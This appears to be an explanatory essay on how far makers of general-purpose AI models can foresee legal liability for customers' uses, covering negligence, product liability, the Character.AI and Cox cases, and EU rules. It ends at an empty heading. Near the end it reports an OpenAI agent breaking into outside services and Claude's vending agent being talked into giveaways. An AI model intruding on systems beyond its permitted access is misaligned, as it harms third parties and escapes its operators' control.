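# Can makers of general-purpose AI models foresee the legal risks of uses they never see?

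## Who makes the model, who uses it, and what legal risk means

A general-purpose AI model is one that people can use for many different tasks, most of them chosen by someone other than its maker. The large language models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are familiar examples. The company that trains such a model, called the developer, supplies it to thousands of other businesses, which turn it into customer-service bots, drafting tools for lawyers or software for sorting job applicants. Some of these products break the law or help their users break it. Legislators and courts then have to decide how much of this the developer should have foreseen and what it should have told its customers.

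Legal risks are much easier to foresee for software with one fixed job. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts general-purpose models with task-specific systems, such as a program that scores loan applications. The builders of a task-specific system start from examples of the one thing it must predict and often work alongside the customer, so both know, or can work out, what might go wrong. The builders of a general-purpose language model start from ordinary text with some of the words hidden and train the model to fill them in. In doing so, the model forms an internal representation of language that can then be used for tasks nobody trained it to do.

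A business can adapt the finished model by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples) or by writing instructions for it, known as a prompt. It can fine-tune the model without knowing how the developer built it, as Wang and colleagues point out, and the developer need not know how or why the business does so. The definitions in the EU's 2024 AI Act, reproduced online in the European Commission's *Article 3*, similarly describe a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can become part of "a variety of downstream systems or applications".

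### From the developer to the person affected

The downstream developer comes after the developer, and is a business that modifies the model or builds a product on it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished product on real people or tasks. The person affected comes last. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call this person the recipient, meaning someone who experiences what the AI does but had no part in producing it.

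Suppose a software firm with a dozen employees sells a résumé screener that runs on another company's general-purpose model. The firm has written a page of instructions telling the model to compare a résumé with a job advertisement, score it out of ten and give two sentences of reasons. When someone applies for a job, the firm's software sends the model the instructions, the advertisement and the résumé, then ranks the applicant by the score it gets back. A regional chain of clinics buys the screener and decides to interview only people who score seven or more. An applicant for a receptionist job scores six and receives a form rejection letter. The model's developer has never heard of the screener, the clinics or the applicant.

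The software firm is the downstream developer and the clinics are the deployers. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) uses nearly the same case as an example of what he calls an integrator, with a firm that builds a model into a screening system for human resources. Real chains are often messier. One company may fine-tune the model on personnel records and a second may turn the result into a product. A large technology company may train a model, build a recruiting tool on it and use the tool on its own applicants, so that it holds every role except the applicant's.

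Writers on the subject use different names for these parties, and "deployer" causes the most confusion. Reed and colleagues use it for the business that adapts the model, so the software firm is their deployer and the clinics are the "user". Under the AI Act, the clinics are the deployer, as above, and the software firm is a "provider" of an AI system. The firm is also a "downstream provider" because it integrates a model.

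### Three routes of supply

The model can reach the software firm in three ways, and they leave the developer with very different views of what happens next.

With direct access over the internet, the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Customers' software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and customers pay for what they use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells this kind of access to businesses that build their own applications. In *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, Rijo (2026) gives a retailer's customer-service bot and an advertising agency's reporting system as typical products, and reports that 11,900 Anthropic customers spend more than $100,000. No developer could follow that many businesses closely. But every request passes through the developer's machines, so it can examine traffic as far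 as its contracts and privacy promises allow, and it can close an account. It sees only the text going in and the text coming out. In the clinics' case, it would see the résumé and the mark of six, but not the cut-off at seven or the form letter.

Cloud companies also resell models. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as resellers of Anthropic's models. Their services are called Bedrock, Vertex AI and Foundry, respectively. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, explains in its Bedrock documentation, *Data protection*, that the developer gives AWS the model, and AWS copies it, with the software that runs it, into accounts that only the Bedrock team operates. The developer can't access those accounts, so it can't see the logs, the customers' prompts or the model's replies.

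AWS polices the use of models on Bedrock in the developer's place. Under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the customer is responsible for its inputs and the model's outputs, while AWS may run automated checks for breaches of its own rules and the model developers' policies. AWS can ask a customer to explain its use and suspend access if the customer does not answer. For most OpenAI models, an automated filter flags requests, and AWS keeps the flagged ones for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for that long, with exceptions for some customers, and its staff may review what the filter flags. AWS shares none of this with the developers.

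How much a developer can learn about customers who use its model through a reseller depends partly on the contracts. When Fable 5 first arrived on Bedrock, AWS required customers to agree to share their data with Anthropic, the model's developer, because Anthropic wanted 30 days of inputs and outputs and human review of them. AWS has since changed the arrangement.

The remaining route is to download the model's weights, which are the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Some developers publish them as a file, as Meta has done with its Llama models. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, fine-tune it and pass on the result. The developer has no traffic to examine or account to close. Teichmann argues that developers give up direct control over later use when they release the weights, and that this explains the AI Act's lighter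 duties for open models. If the résumé firm had taken this route, the developer would not even have a billing record of the firm.

### What each party knows and controls

Developers mostly use documents to communicate with businesses they cannot inspect. A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model, covering its purpose, tests, limits and risks. An intended-use statement, which may be part of the card, is the developer's account of what the model is for and what it is unsuited to. The acceptable-use policy is the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do with the model. According to Teichmann, the downstream developer is supposed to read the model card, use it to assess the risks of its own product, and write further documentation for the deployer.

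The résumé case shows how much stays behind with each party.

| Party | Knows | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (trained the model) | How it trained and tested the model; which failures the tests turned up | Training data, built-in safeguards, terms of use; access to the model, unless it has published the weights |
| Downstream developer (the software firm) | What the screener is for; its own instructions and changes | The instructions, any fine-tuning, how the screener presents its marks |
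| Deployer (the clinics) | The jobs, the applicants, who reads the ranked list | The cut-off, whether a person reviews rejections, whether to use the screener at all |
| Person affected (the applicant) | Her own record and the outcome; perhaps not that software had a part in it | Very little beyond the power to complain or sue |

Reed and colleagues conclude that nobody in such a chain has complete information, and they give three reasons why the organisation that has to manage a risk may never learn of it. Companies keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. A company may have created a risk without noticing. And some risks arise only when the work of several companies is combined. Their account draws on earlier legal scholarship, not a survey of firms. The résumé screener illustrates the last reason. If the model scores applicants with a gap in their employment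 half a point lower, that may change nothing when a manager reads the whole list. But if the clinics refuse to look at anyone below seven, it may exclude many women who took time off to raise children. The developer could test the model and the clinics could set the cut-off without either knowing how the other had contributed to the risk.

Teichmann applies the same division to foresight. Developers can foresee generic risks, such as a language model's tendency to produce disinformation or the chance that someone will use it to write malware. Downstream businesses are better placed to foresee the risks of a particular setting. Teichmann gives the example of an employer, which should expect a hiring tool to discriminate and should check it for bias.

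### Two meanings of legal risk

"Legal risk" can refer to what the clinics do or to what happens to the developer as a result. Violation risk is how likely, and how often, a given use of the model will lead to a breach of law. Liability risk is the chance that a court or regulator will hold the developer responsible for that breach. (A developer can also break the law by itself, as copyright owners allege in lawsuits over training data, but that requires no forecast of what strangers will do.)

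Violation risk is also narrower than risk in the AI Act, where the European Commission's text defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A lawful rejection can harm an applicant, and an employer can break the law by omitting a required notice while harming hardly anyone.

Violation risk and liability risk often differ. Teichmann notes that in the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission holds employers responsible for discriminatory results of AI hiring under Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination. If the screener unlawfully disadvantages women, the clinics may face a claim whether or not anyone pursues the developer. Wang and colleagues describe a general reluctance in law to blame the makers of general-purpose technology with substantial lawful uses. Telephone makers, for example, are not held responsible for crimes that people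 plan by telephone. Technology with both lawful and harmful uses is called dual-use, and nearly every general-purpose model is dual-use. Model makers can also be compared to component suppliers, firms that provide a part or raw material for another firm's finished product. Wang and colleagues think this comparison is awkward because fine-tuning changes the part itself, and nobody can cleanly separate it from the product afterwards.

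Foreseeability connects the two risks. An event is reasonably foreseeable if a careful person in the supplier's position should have expected it, whether or not the supplier did, and liability usually extends only to what was foreseeable. A developer's ability to predict violations therefore affects both the warnings it can give and the blame it may bear. The AI Act uses a related term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for a use outside the provider's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The definition covers AI systems, such as the finished screener, but does not mention general-purpose models.

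### Violations, applications and acts

How much a developer can foresee depends on how specific the prediction has to be. It might predict a kind of violation, such as customers using the model in ways that amount to hiring discrimination. It might predict a kind of application, for example that someone will build a résumé screener on the model and that such screeners will tend to mark down people with employment gaps. Or it might predict a particular act, such as a named clinic unlawfully rejecting a named applicant.

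Each prediction requires different information. To name hiring discrimination as a danger, a developer needs a general knowledge of employment law and of how its model tends to behave. To make a prediction about résumé screeners, it must first think of that use, and perhaps test the model on invented résumés. To predict the particular rejection, it would need the software firm's instructions, the clinics' cut-off, the applicant's record, the other applicants' records and the local law.

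Wang and colleagues make two claims about these levels that are easy to confuse. They write that many eventual applications of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible to foresee. They add that the complexity of the models probably makes specific outcomes unforeseeable "even where the general domain of use can be predicted in advance". Someone could accept the second claim and reject the first, holding that résumé screeners were always an obvious use but that no one could have predicted what the clinics did with theirs.

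Suppose that 1,000 employers use hiring screeners that run on the same model, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of breaking discrimination law in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996 per cent, and the expected number is ten. The developer could be almost certain that some employer would break the law, but a prediction that a particular employer would do so would be wrong 99 times in 100. The figures are invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. Screeners that share a model also share its faults, so many employers might break the law in the same year, or almost none.

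The level of detail also affects how useful a warning is to its reader. "This model may produce discriminatory results" is a safe prediction but gives the clinics little to act on. "Marks fall for applicants with employment gaps, so do not reject anyone on a fixed cut-off" would tell them what to change. To write the second warning, the developer would need to have thought of résumé screeners and tested for the fault.

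## What statutes and courts ask a supplier to foresee

Laws differ in how much a supplier has to foresee. Some require only that a careful developer would have expected hiring discrimination somewhere among its customers. Others depend on what the developer actually knew or intended, and a few can make it pay for harm it had no way to predict. Laws also protect against different injuries, so a developer may face a strict rule if someone dies and no rule if someone is unfairly denied a job interview.

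### Negligence and how to describe the harm

In the United States, people harmed by someone else's carelessness usually sue for negligence. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their injury, and that the link between the two was close enough for liability to be fair, a requirement lawyers call proximate cause. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that foreseeability matters to duty, breach and proximate cause. The article is about injuries caused by autonomous AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little or no human supervision.

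Abungu expects claimants in such cases to describe the risk in general terms, and defendants to describe the particular chain of events and argue that it was too remote or novel for anyone to have expected.

Whether a developer could have foreseen a harm depends on how the harm is described, as the résumé screener shows. Suppose a half-point deduction for a gap in her employment leaves a mother just below the clinics' cut-off. Her lawyer could say that a model trained on human writing had marked a woman down, which anyone who knew the technology would expect to happen to some applicant somewhere. The developer's lawyer could say that one person missed one interview because of a combination of an unknown firm's page of instructions, a half-point deduction and a cut-off chosen by a chain of clinics. Both descriptions are accurate, but the developer could have foreseen the harm only as the first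 describes it.

A court might also settle on something in between, namely that screeners built on the model tend to mark down people with employment gaps. Whether a careful developer would have known about this tendency depends on whether it should have tested for the tendency.

Whether the broad or narrow description prevails depends on the stage of the case and the state. On breach, the jury decides whether the defendant was careless, and most US courts do not require that the defendant could have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers. On proximate cause, the jury asks whether the injury was the same general kind as the foreseeable risk. That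 test is still fairly broad, but a claim can fail because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events, so the developer's lawyer would have another chance to argue for the narrow description.

Judges decide whether the defendant owed a duty, and states disagree most on how they should do so. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from that decision. Cardi's survey of US case law, on which Abungu relies, found that most courts look closely at the particular injury or risk, while only a handful consistently ask whether the defendant's conduct created some general range of harm. A judge who finds no duty ends the case before a jury hears how the developer tested its model. According to Abungu, Kentucky's courts moved towards the general approach mainly because judges had been ending too many cases early in defendants' favour.

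Abungu wants courts that focus on the particular harm to define foreseeability more broadly. In one of the article's invented cases, a hospital's AI agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. Under the narrow approach, the family would have to show that the developer could have foreseen this specific scheduling error. Abungu would instead have judges who are deciding whether a developer owed a duty treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it results from an autonomous agent being misused, malfunctioning or acting against human intentions (misalignment). The developer could still argue to the jury that it had taken reasonable care, or that the harm was too remote.

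The argument for this change is that developers chose to build models they cannot predict. They could have used simpler and more transparent methods, such as decision trees, but preferred opaque ones because they were more accurate and could do more. Abungu concludes that developers should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability they created. One objection is that opacity comes with the technology and nobody chose it. Another is that the whole industry builds models this way. Abungu answers the second objection by noting that courts have often found an industry's customs careless.

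This argument is more convincing about the model's behaviour than about its customers. No one has built a decision tree that can draft a contract and assess a résumé, so the developer's choice was whether to build a general-purpose model at all. No change to the model's design would have let the developer foresee that the clinics would pick seven as their cut-off. One could similarly argue that the developer chose to sell to thousands of businesses without asking what they were doing, and should not benefit from its ignorance. But that would be a complaint about how it sells the model, and the remedy would be to ask customers more questions.

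Abungu's proposal also covers only personal injury, not financial loss. American negligence law seldom compensates a purely financial loss such as a missed job, so the rejected applicant would normally rely on employment law. Foresight matters less there, because under Title VII the clinics could be liable for a selection method that disproportionately excludes women and is not justified by the needs of the job, even if they never meant to exclude anyone.

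### Component suppliers and the Character.AI case

Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. A lawsuit over Character.AI, an app on which users talk to chatbots that play characters, raised the question of whether this liability extends to a company that supplied the model inside someone else's product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on the app. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, where both founders had worked on language models.

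In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Google asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the claims against it, and the judge refused in May 2025. Under the Florida test that the court applied, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The maker is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration created a defect that caused the harm. The test, as the court stated it, does not require that the maker could have foreseen the harm.

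Garcia had to show that Google supplied a component of the app. The court wrote that Google would not have done so if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to a model that Google had described publicly. But Garcia alleged that Google had built the first version of the underlying model, contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and supplied computing services without which the app "wouldn't be a product". The court thought that this much involvement could amount to a substantial part in integrating the component into the app. It contrasted an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn. Another court had found this insufficient because most components are designed to work in a finished product. Garcia alleged that the defect was the model's imitation of a human being, which led the boy to read too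 much into its words.

*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, sharply criticizes the ruling. Goldman, a law professor, reads the ruling as suggesting that any company that lets others use its model in their products could be strictly liable for the harm those products do. He fears that developers would respond by keeping their models for their own products.

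Most developers are much less involved with their customers than Google allegedly was with Character Technologies. The résumé firm's developer sells the firm the same access it sells everyone else and does not help design the screener, so it looks more like the maker of the car seats. Goldman's worry is more serious if the model itself is defective, because a component's maker can then be liable even if it took no part in the integration. A court would have to decide whether a tendency to mark down applicants for employment gaps is a defect in a model that can also write poems and correct spreadsheets, or becomes one only when someone uses the model to rank people.

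Garcia also claimed that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies, meaning that it knowingly helped the company commit a wrong. For this claim, she had to show that Google actually knew what the company was doing. Carelessness or even recklessness in failing to find out would not have been enough. Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on LaMDA, an earlier language model that Character Technologies' founders had worked on. Google's staff had warned that users might read too much meaning into such a model's words, and in 2021 Google had refused to release LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies. The judge held that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

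Google's own safety research therefore became evidence against it, and a company that had never studied the danger would have been harder to sue on this ground. Ignorance protects a company less under negligence law, which also covers dangers that a careful company would have discovered.

Aiding and abetting also requires substantial help. Routine services offered to all customers do not count, and in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided ISIS by letting it use the platform like everyone else. The Florida judge distinguished Google's services because Google had allegedly tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. A developer that sells standard API access is in a position closer to Twitter's, at least until it helps a customer design a product.

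The negligence claim required less knowledge about any particular user. Under Florida law, a duty arises when someone's activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and that person can control the risk. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida found that Garcia had alleged enough, since the defendants had released the app to the public while allegedly aware of its dangers. The control requirement could help a developer that has published its weights and can no longer intervene, although the developer did control the decision to publish.

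The court also let a claim for failure to warn proceed. As it described the law, a claimant usually cannot blame her injury on the wording of a product's warning if she did not read it or already knew of the danger. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known of the risks, which was enough at that stage of the case.

Because the ruling was on a motion to dismiss, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide only whether they made a plausible claim. She did not find that Google had supplied the model, that the app was defective or that it had caused the boy's death. Google disputed the central allegation, telling reporters that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component part of it, according to ABC7 News in *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*. The court also could not consider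 whether Google or Character Technologies had dealt with the concerns about LaMDA after 2021, according to Eric Goldman's blog.

No court will answer those questions in Garcia's case unless the parties revive it. They agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the lawsuit, giving them 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court documents did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). Lawyers for Google and Character.AI also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The ruling in Garcia's case is one trial judge's view, so other courts may find it persuasive but need not follow it.

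### When knowledge is not enough

American copyright law requires more than knowledge to hold a supplier liable for its customers' infringement. The leading case is *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, which the Supreme Court decided on 25 March 2026. Cox sells internet access to millions of people, and some of them used it to share music illegally. A monitoring company had told Cox of more than 160,000 instances, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but the music companies argued that it had done too little.

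A jury agreed with them in 2019 and awarded $1 billion for the copying of more than 10,000 works. An appeals court threw out the award but upheld the finding that Cox was liable for contributory infringement, or its part in infringement by others (Stohr, 2026, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*). The Supreme Court reversed that finding. It held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster, *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). The copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

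Cox had notices identifying the internet connections involved, so it did not have to predict infringement. If knowledge that specific is not enough for liability, neither is a developer's general expectation that some customers will infringe copyright. A general-purpose model with many lawful uses is also hard to describe as tailored to infringement. That might change if a company fine-tuned it to reproduce one band's lyrics and sold it for that purpose.

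All nine justices ruled for Cox, and Justice Thomas wrote the opinion for seven of them. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but not the reasoning. She would have kept a broader test under which a supplier can be liable for contributing materially to infringement, as AIPLA, an association of intellectual-property lawyers, explains in *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

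The law firm Knobbe Martens suggests in *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* that the *Cox* ruling may affect generative AI services. The ruling probably helps developers when users employ a model to infringe, but it does not address a developer's own infringement. A copyright owner might argue that the developer made the copy, because a language model produces the text itself, whereas an internet provider carries files that its subscribers choose. *Cox* also does not settle disputes over copying works to train a model, since those too concern the developer's own conduct.

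*Cox* is also a rule about copyright. Crouch (2026) notes in *Knowledge Isn't Enough* that the copyright statute, unlike patent law, has no particular framework for contributory infringement, so judges have developed the doctrine themselves. Under the patent statute, a company that sells a component can be liable if it knows the component is especially made or adapted for infringing a patent, unless the component is a staple product with substantial lawful uses. Garcia's claims rested on Florida's law of negligence and defective products, which *Cox* did not change. A developer that receives the same kind of report about two customers could therefore be free to ignore the one about pirated songs but have to act on the one about physical danger.

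### Foreseeable misuse and defective components in the EU

The EU's AI Act makes companies assess risks before anyone is harmed. Its duties depend heavily on an AI system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider defines this purpose through its instructions, sales and promotional material, and technical documentation. A use outside that purpose can still count as reasonably foreseeable misuse.

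Hiring software is on the Act's list of high-risk systems. As the screener's provider, the résumé firm would have to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when employers use the screener as intended. It would also have to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Even if the firm told employers never to reject anyone on the score alone, it would have to consider that busy employers might do so. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

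These duties require the firm to predict how a type of tool will be used. It has to know how employers use hiring screeners, but it doesn't have to foresee what one clinic will do to one applicant.

The developer of the underlying model has different duties. All developers of general-purpose models must meet some requirements, chiefly on documentation and copyright, with exceptions for open models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale from one business to the next. It must also significantly affect the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of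 actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Hiring discrimination might fit this definition if thousands of screeners shared a fault. But the Commission's July 2025 code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, requires them to consider only four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code covers other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, only if the developer identifies them as systemic, so a developer could follow it carefully without testing its model on résumés.

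People who suffer harm can use the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. It also defines a component broadly enough to include intangible items such as a model. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the injured person can claim from the makers of both the component and the product, without having to prove that either was careless.

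A court must still consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer can generally defend itself by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may exclude this defence in some cases. The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a developer could not rely on its own failure to look. A component maker has a further defence if the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer.

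The component defence would matter in disputes between developers and their customers. Suppose a firm built an app on a general-purpose model to calculate drug doses, and a patient took ten times the right amount. The developer might blame the firm for designing a product that relied on the model for arithmetic. The firm might reply that a model that misplaces a decimal point is defective in any product. Their dispute would be more about the app's design than about what the developer had predicted.

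The rejected applicant could not claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, and its preamble states that discrimination alone does not trigger liability.

### Strict liability and the return of foreseeability

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts, even if the owner took precautions.

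A strictly liable developer would instead need to estimate the total cost of violations across its customers. In the earlier example of 1,000 employers, the developer could expect about ten violations a year without knowing which employers would be involved. If each violation cost it a hypothetical $50,000, it could expect to pay $500,000 a year, which it could cover by charging each customer $500 more annually. Insurers set premiums in much the same way. This approach works less well if a shared fault causes the claims to arrive all at once.

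The idea gained support in 2026 after AI agents caused trouble outside the companies that ran them. Porcaro wrote *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) in July, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into several outside services, including that of the AI company Hugging Face. He argues that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, and he proposes applying the American doctrine of ultrahazardous activities, which imposes strict liability for work such as blasting with explosives. Several US senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

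In the OpenAI case, the developer itself was running the agent and did not have to foresee a stranger's conduct, so the incident offers only limited support for strict liability for what customers do. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, also limits the ultrahazardous doctrine to activities that are out of the ordinary and create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care. A developer would argue that people use its model mostly for writing emails and computer code, which is neither unusual nor physically dangerous.

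The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, took a different approach in July 2026, when it published a draft bill that any US state could adopt. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify the most capable general-purpose models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It covers models that can work in at least two areas of human thought and that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption if they operated without meaningful human control. A harmful output would count as the model's product "without regard to whether the specific output was foreseen by any person". The developer could not defend itself by saying the model had acted unexpectedly.

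A claimant would still have to show that the model was defective, and under the bill foreseeability matters again when a third party has changed the model. The developer is not the manufacturer if someone else's "substantial alteration" was the proximate cause of the harm. An alteration is substantial only if it changes the model's abilities, behaviour or risks in a way that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen when it released or last updated the model. Routine fine-tuning and prompt writing do not qualify, nor does any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable".

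The exception exists because it would be hard to justify making a developer pay for something that another company had turned into a different product. The bill distinguishes an ordinary adaptation from a transformation by what the developer could have expected. The EU's new directive uses a similar test. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control takes on the liability of a manufacturer, and one test of a substantial modification is whether the original manufacturer foresaw the change in its risk assessment.

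The Future of Life Institute's draft bill requires the developer to prove that the alteration was unforeseeable, whereas in an ordinary negligence case the injured person has to prove that the harm was foreseeable. A developer would seldom succeed with this exception in a case like the résumé screener, because the firm only wrote a page of instructions. The exception would be more useful if someone had altered the developer's published weights by a new and surprising method. But the developer would struggle if the alteration only removed the model's safeguards by fine-tuning, because the bill elsewhere lists this as something to test for when a company publishes its weights.

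Other parts of the bill also depend on foresight. In deciding whether a model is defective, a court would consider whether the developer had prepared for reasonably foreseeable misuse and had tested the model in any high-risk field where its use was foreseeable. A model could also be defective if the developer "knew or should have known of a risk of harm" and gave inadequate warnings to businesses and people further along the supply chain. The developer would therefore have to think about likely uses, modifications and misuses, even though it need not have foreseen the output that did the damage.

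Kahn's article says strict liability might not work, might restrict open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. The last two risks arise because developers cannot control how their models are used. A company that must pay for harm from uses it cannot see has a reason to stop publishing weights, and to sell a finished résumé screener itself instead of supplying the small firms that now compete to make one. Eric Goldman's blog makes the same prediction about component liability and adds that it would concentrate an industry that a few large companies already dominate. These are forecasts that no jurisdiction has yet tested on general-purpose models.

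Another objection is that liability cannot prevent an accident that nobody could have foreseen, because no one would have known what precaution to take. Abungu discusses a version that the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating direct at negligence law. Abungu partly agrees but replies that liability also compensates the injured and may encourage general precautions, such as making models more transparent. That reply is stronger for developers that can still make changes after release. A developer that serves its model through an API could respond to the first few claims by altering the model or its terms, even if it had foreseen none of them.

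Strict liability for the developer could also weaken the incentives of the party with the most relevant knowledge. The clinics chose the cut-off and could abandon it at any time, but they would have less reason to do so if the developer always paid. The Future of Life Institute's draft partly addresses this objection by making developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable if their own conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. The injured person could collect the full damages from one of them, which could then recover shares from the others. When setting those shares, a court would consider how much each of them knew about the model's behaviour and risks.

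Joint liability also protects claimants when the company closest to them cannot pay. CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) that Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". A family with a new claim against such a company would have a strong practical reason to pursue the supplier of its model. The company's inability to pay may be a good reason to make the supplier pay, but it does not show whether the supplier could have foreseen the harm.

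The table compares the rules by the knowledge they require and the level of prediction involved.

| Legal rule | What the supplier must have known or intended | Level of prediction required |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence (US states) | What a careful company in its position would have expected | Usually the kind of harm; in many states the judge looks at the particular injury or risk when deciding on duty |
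| Liability of component makers (Florida) | Nothing, if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker helped to integrate it and so created the defect | None stated in the test |
| Aiding and abetting (Florida) | Actual knowledge of the customer's wrongdoing, along with substantial help | None; the supplier must know of the wrong itself |
| Contributory copyright infringement (US) | Intent that customers infringe, shown by inducement or a tailored service | None; even certain knowledge is not enough |
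| AI Act, provider of a high-risk system | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse | The application |
| AI Act, developer of a model with systemic risk | Possible large-scale risks from the model | The kind of harm |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No fault needed, but there is usually a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect | The foreseeable use of the product |
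| Future of Life Institute's model bill | No knowledge of the harmful output; for failure to warn, what the developer knew or should have known | The kinds of use, misuse and modification |

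## Arguments for and against the possibility of prediction

Negligence law and the AI Act both assume that a careful developer can foresee at least some of what its customers will do. Some scholars and technologists doubt this, arguing that a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to list and that many risks arise only from a deployer's tools, data and setting. Others answer that developers could foresee much more if they had a reason to look.

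### Too many uses and too many settings

A developer that tests its model on a hundred uses learns little about a use it never thought of. Even a complete list of uses would leave out the settings in which customers use the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) develops this second point, arguing that the AI Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear limits when deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the law can divide responsibility among parties with distinct roles. AI agents strain these assumptions because they plan over many steps, use outside tools and adapt as they go. The paper also argues that agents widen the existing gaps between what developers, downstream businesses and deployers know.

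The opening example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers for drinks the staff wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them and lost money over the month. Anthropic tried again months later with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, and the results in its own offices improved substantially. But at *The Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

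Anthropic had tested this system on the same job, yet its success in one office did not carry over to another. However, this evidence comes from only two offices, and none of the failures broke the law. The first trial had also shown that employees could talk Claude into bad deals, so anyone who knew of it could have predicted that journalists would get things for free, though not details such as the fish.

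Such failures often look more predictable afterwards than they did before. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) borrows Nassim Taleb's term "black swan" for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain in hindsight. The paper is concerned with disasters on the scale of a financial crisis, but smaller failures present the same difficulty. Once someone has traced a rejected applicant's low score to a gap in her employment, the fault seems obvious, but before release the developer would have had to pick it out from thousands of other possible faults.

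### The general-tool argument

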